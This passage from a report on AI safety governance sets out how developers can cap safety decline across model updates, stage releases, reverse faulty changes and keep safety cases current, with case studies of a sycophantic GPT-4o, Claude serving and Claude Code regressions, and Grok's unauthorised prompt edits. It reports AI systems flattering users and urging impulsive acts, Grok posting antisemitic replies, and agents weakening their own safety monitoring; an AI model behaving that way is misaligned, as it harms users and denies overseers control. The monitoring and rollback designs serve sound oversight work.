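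| Fresh hidden tests | Reduce the benefit of learning or memorising old questions | Experts must keep writing new questions and checking their difficulty |
| Freeze | Keeps the system still while reviewers examine it | Delays repairs and creates a backlog of changes |

The total allowance is the most important of these because only it defines how much decline is too much. If a developer allows risk to rise by 25% in total, four increases of 5%, each on top of the last, would fit and a fifth would not. Since nobody can measure such small steps reliably, the developer should apply the limit to the measured difference from the original. The coding agent's plan caps unsafe answers at 30 per 1,000 harmful requests, compared with 20 for the approved version, regardless of the number of updates.

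A bad version can still pass by chance. With 1,000 requests, a version that gives 35 unsafe answers per 1,000 on average has about a 22% chance of passing. With 10,000 requests and a cap of 300, the chance is below 1%. The developer could use the smaller test for each weekly update and the larger one for every tenth update.

Dates and counts work best together, with a full reassessment after, say, six months or 15 changes, whichever comes first. Anthropic's Risk Reports already follow a calendar, but a calendar alone allows any number of updates between reports. The limit could be set at 15 changes because, as calculated earlier, 15 increases of 5% would roughly double the risk. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts review the system comprehensively every couple of years, with an automatic policy governing the updates in between, but frontier AI changes quickly enough to need a shorter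 interval.

A full reassessment can approve the current version as a new baseline, but it should not automatically renew the allowance for decline. Otherwise, the system could decline by another 25% before each review. Heart implants modified through dozens of supplements show how much a product can change under one approval. Reviewers should keep the original limit unless they explicitly decide that a higher risk is acceptable and record why.

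Freezes are useful mainly during these reviews. If a review takes three weeks and the agent changes every week, the finished report will describe a version that nobody uses any more. The developer can keep training and testing new versions during the freeze, as long as it doesn't release them. It should make an exception for urgent security repairs, then add them to the review. When the freeze ends, the developer should release the waiting changes in small groups.

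### When an improvement can offset a loss

An improvement can restore part of the allowance if it reduces the same harm, for the same users, on an equally demanding test. Suppose one update raises the coding agent's unsafe answers from 20 to 28 per 1,000, and a later one lowers them to 21. The developer has then used one of its ten permitted extra unsafe answers per 1,000, instead of eight. The improvement counts only while it remains in the system.

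As under the nuclear rule, better protection against one harm should not offset weaker protection against another. A better monitor should also not automatically offset a new hacking ability, because the safety case would then depend much more on the monitor. Reviewers could accept that exchange in a full review, but they should not accept it through routine accounting.

Even a total for one kind of harm can hide losses, as in the comparison of the coding agent's two monitors. If an update fixes 10 of the agent's 20 unsafe answers per 1,000 requests but introduces 10 others, the total stays at 20. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies these losses, called "negative flips", which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which two versions choose different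 outcomes, such as answering or refusing. Here that share would be 2%, and a reviewer could read the 20 requests whose outcomes changed.

It is harder to decide whether an improvement in one update should leave room for a later update to make the system worse. If an update reduces unsafe answers from 20 to 5, a rule that compares updates only with the original version would let the next one raise them to 30. The Baseline policy lost its gains in much the same way. But if the developer could never go above 5 again, it might hesitate to release the safer version. A reasonable compromise is to allow a small margin above the best approved version's count while keeping the original cap of 30. For the most severe harms, that margin should be close to zero.

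A developer that finds a version over the limit should withdraw it or restrict its use, even if it expects the next update to fix the problem, because a later fix won't undo harm to people in the meantime.

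## Releasing, watching and reversing a change

An update can pass every planned test and still fail in use, because testers check only for problems they have thought of. A staged release limits how many people encounter a fault the tests missed. The developer first gives the new version to its own staff, then to a small share of customers, then to more, comparing it with the old version at each stage. Before the release starts, the developer writes down which results would make it restore the old version.

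### What each stage can detect

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier sections does 10,000 jobs a day, and the developer releases an update over three weeks. The table gives, for each stage, the chance that a fault occurs at least once, assuming it affects jobs at random.

| Stage | Jobs done by the new version | Fault in 1 job in 1,000 | Fault in 1 job in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only, one week | 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
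| 5% of customers' jobs, one week | 3,500 | 97% | 30% |
| 25% of customers' jobs, one week | 17,500 | Almost 100% | 83% |

Somebody still has to notice the fault, and staff are good at this because they can read the logs and ask the engineers about anything odd. In 2026, OpenAI restored only limited access to a model built for long tasks after failures in internal use, according to IT Brief New Zealand. OpenAI turned the failures into tests and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in production. But employees mostly use an agent for their own kind of work, and few of them attack it.

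A small release to customers tests the update on a wider range of work. The developer should choose the customers at random and keep the others on the old version during the same week, since a comparison with last month would confuse the update's effects with changes in what customers ask for. Suppose customers undo 2% of the old version's jobs. With 3,500 jobs on each version, the developer could reliably detect a rise to 4%, but detecting a rise to 2.5% would take about 14,000 jobs on each. In practice, the developer would need somewhat more jobs because those from the same customer resemble one another.

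Some faults take time to appear, however many jobs a version runs. Engineers therefore use soak periods, in which a version stays at one stage for a fixed time before it moves to the next. A one-week soak would miss damage that builds up in an agent's memory over a month. It could also miss an attack that nobody tries until the new version reaches everyone.

The developer might decide to restore the old version if customers undo more than 3% of jobs during the 5% stage, or at once if the agent leaves its sandbox. An agent whose usual rate of 2% hadn't changed would almost never exceed 3% by chance, while one whose rate had doubled to 4% almost always would. The developer should set the 3% limit before the release because people who have just launched a product have reasons to explain away bad numbers. One engineer on duty should be able to reverse a change without asking anyone, even if releasing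 it took several approvals.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a training reward for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

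OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable results and launched the update.

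The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, which is close to what the new reward signal had trained the model to achieve. Testers would have had a better chance of catching it if they had shown the model a series of bad plans and counted how often it praised them. The experts' doubts were reason enough to limit the update to a small share of users while somebody wrote such a test.

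By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The original release had reached everyone in about a day, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Holding the release at 5% of users over the weekend would have exposed roughly 25 million people. But fewer users would have sent fewer complaints, so OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise the problem.

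OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that problems such as deception or a bad personality could block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates. It had expected this update to be subtle and had not announced it, but afterwards concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

### Faults in the serving software

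In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers because of three faults in the infrastructure that runs them. One fault affected a small share of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and worsened from August 29, according to the company notice quoted by Willison (2025). *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, a copy of Anthropic's September 2025 account, traces the worsening to a change in load balancing, which distributes requests among servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.

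An engineer screening the load-balancing change would probably have considered it harmless, and it would have been without the earlier fault. The other faults overlapped with the first and produced confusing symptoms across three kinds of hardware. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes and put fixes in place by September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

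Testing the model before release could not have revealed faults that arose later in the serving system. Anthropic could have caught them sooner by regularly sending the same questions to every type of live server and comparing the answers. A score averaged over all servers might have missed them. If a fault reaches 1% of requests and spoils half of those, the average falls by only half a percentage point, while the score on the faulty servers falls by 50 points.

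### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026 with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Why Anthropic missed the problem | Check that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays | March 4 to April 7 | Internal tests showed only slightly lower quality | A trial in which customers used both settings on hard tasks |
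| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour, with a bug that cleared it again at every later turn | March 26 to April 10 | The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it | Leaving sessions idle and resuming them in the exact public version |
| Adding a prompt instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | Several weeks of tests showed no decline | A broader set of tests, one of which later showed a 3% drop |

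Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. It also added notices explaining how to change the lower default effort setting, but most users kept it.

One outsider, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun doing less research before editing code and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims but closely matches the symptoms she reported. Customers who keep detailed logs can therefore detect a decline that the developer's tests miss.

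Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run broad tests on every change to its system prompt. It also promised soak periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the agent less intelligent.

### Changes that nobody approved

Staged release works only if every change goes through it. On May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement printed by VentureBeat that the edit was unauthorised and circumvented its review process for prompts. The company had already blamed an unauthorised change for Grok's behaviour in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

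xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts, promising stronger checks on employees and setting up a monitoring team that works around the clock. The most direct safeguard would be software that refuses to load a prompt unless its digital fingerprint matches an approved version. A review process that an employee can bypass is not enough.

Grok failed again in July, when an update to other code brought back old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. Those instructions included not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and reflecting the tone of the posts Grok was answering. Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI found the harmful lines by removing instructions and observing the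 effect.

Publishing prompts had not prevented this. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that a few days earlier, xAI had openly told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI blamed the old instructions, but outsiders cannot tell how much the new one contributed. Before the update, xAI could have assembled the complete text the model would receive, compared it with the approved text and tested it on hostile threads. Releasing the update to a small share of users first would probably also have exposed such a conspicuous fault.

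AI agents can also make unapproved changes. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A system must therefore not be able to change its own baseline. An agent may propose an edit to its prompt, tests, monitor or alarm settings, but people must approve it, and the agent's account should not have permission to apply it. The same restriction should cover the baseline record and the software that releases new versions.

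The developer also needs to know when monitoring stops. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists several ways monitors fail, including outdated information, wrong thresholds, interruptions and too many alerts. It recommends specifying in advance what happens when a monitor fails, and keeping critical local protections running when a central monitor is unavailable. The coding agent's sandbox, for example, could suspend all jobs if it received no signal from the monitor for a minute.

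### Safety cases that reopen

A dynamic safety case connects this monitoring to the argument that the system is safe. In Lee and colleagues' pattern, a developer supports the claim that a system remains acceptably safe after an update by showing that the update followed the change procedure, that tests found no significant decline, and that live measurements remain within limits set beforehand. These measurements are called safety performance indicators. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), each indicator belongs to a particular claim, and the claim no longer holds if the indicator crosses its threshold.

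*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording five things for each condition: the assumption, the signal, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and who is responsible. The coding agent's entries might look like this:

| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Response and deadline | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches at least 95% of attempts to leave the sandbox | 400 planted attempts each week | Fewer than 380 caught | Restore the last approved version within an hour | Safety engineer on duty |
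| People review the agent's work before accepting it | Share of jobs that customers accept without opening the edited files, measured weekly | More than 20% | Require a second confirmation within a week | Safety committee |
| Every job starts in the state that the developer tested | Fingerprint of the starting files, checked for each job | Any mismatch | Stop the job at once | Automatic stop, then an engineer |

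It is useful to know how far a system is from a threshold even while every claim still holds. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which a system took 4 unsafe actions in 1,500 trials. The developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.61%, which leaves a margin of 0.39 percentage points under a limit of 1%. If a later round of 1,500 trials produced 8 unsafe actions, the upper bound would rise to about 0.96%, and a ninth would push it over the limit. The paper uses a shrinking margin to decide where to test next, but not to predict when a system will fail.

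Most working examples come from fields with narrower systems. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case includes a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. The review also describes ACR Assess-AI, which monitors medical imaging software at several healthcare facilities and has experts follow up. BMW's self-driving cars carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when they can't continue safely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a team that works around the clock to analyse every such manoeuvre in the customer fleet.

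Repairing the safety case's argument is harder to automate. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* tags parts of a safety case, and the tags also record how much new evidence would cost. This helps engineers decide what to recheck first after an update or a persistent alert.

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) proposes checking AI agents on a schedule and after changes to models, tools or permissions. The checks are meant to find operational failures, such as a data source that the agent can no longer reach, and not to prove that its answers are right. *R-BED* (2026) covers far more of the procedure, but its monitoring scheme is still a proposal with illustrative thresholds. None of these is a complete dynamic safety case for a frontier model. Lee and colleagues identify the main obstacles as the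 volume of live data, the difficulty of updating arguments automatically and the lack of common standards.

### When a change cannot be reversed

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because it ran the model on servers it controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep using their copies whatever the developer does. Marketing AI Institute quotes a commentator on the GPT-4o case who pointed out that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore offer the model through its own service first and treat publication as a separate change that needs a full review.

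Restoring an old version also does not undo what the new one did. The coding agent may have spent money or saved misleading notes that the old version will read. The developer should keep a copy of the agent's memory for each customer from before the update and record which version wrote each later entry. Some effects spread beyond the developer's control. A week after the July incident, Grok 4 searched the web for its own surname and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", according to the xAI notice quoted by Willison. xAI had to change the prompts again.

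The old version may have faults of its own. If an update improved the model's coding and also blocked a new attack, restoring the whole old version would make the system vulnerable to that attack again. Keeping filters and other safeguards separate from the model lets engineers reverse one without the other. They should also check that the old version's approval is still valid, since new attacks or new users may have undermined it.

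Reversing a change can disrupt customers who have adapted their prompts and software to the newer version. A developer can help them by keeping several fixed versions available for a stated period, but a business that builds on a supplier's model often cannot control which versions remain available. A dangerous fixed version may also stay in use for months, so contracts should let the developer withdraw a version immediately in an emergency. Customers with important systems should test a fallback beforehand.

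Users may object to a reversal even when the reason for it is obvious. After xAI fixed Grok, some people on X called for "MechaHitler" to return. The users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o also seemed to like it. A developer that sets its rollback limit in advance can specify that popularity will not override a safety failure.

### What an outside reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs to know which decision a safety case supported. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used its published safety case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. They recommend that a safety case used in operation state what triggers a new assessment and when the case stops being valid. It should also explain how near misses and unusual behaviour in use feed back into the risk assessment.

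For each release, the reviewer should receive:

- a timeline of the versions, prompts and safeguards in use, with the share of users who had each;
- all test results, including failures and objections that managers overruled;
- the rollback limits, with proof that the developer set them before the release;
- every alarm and reversal, with the time the developer took to respond;
- any unapproved change, with the person or system that made it.

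The test results must include testers' objections because GPT-4o's scores alone would have looked reassuring. The timeline would help reviewers separate overlapping faults like those in Claude Code. The developer should store these records where neither the product team nor its agents can alter them, and reviewers should choose their own samples.

The nuclear industry's reporting interval of up to 24 months would be far too long for frontier AI, since the faults with published dates lasted between 16 hours and about five weeks. A developer could send the reviewer a monthly summary of ordinary changes, and report within a few days any reversal for safety reasons, unapproved change or failed assumption. The reviewer would then have more evidence than the developer's public account, which may leave out the most important details. xAI's statement on the May incident, for example, did not identify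 who changed Grok's prompt or explain how the edit got past review.
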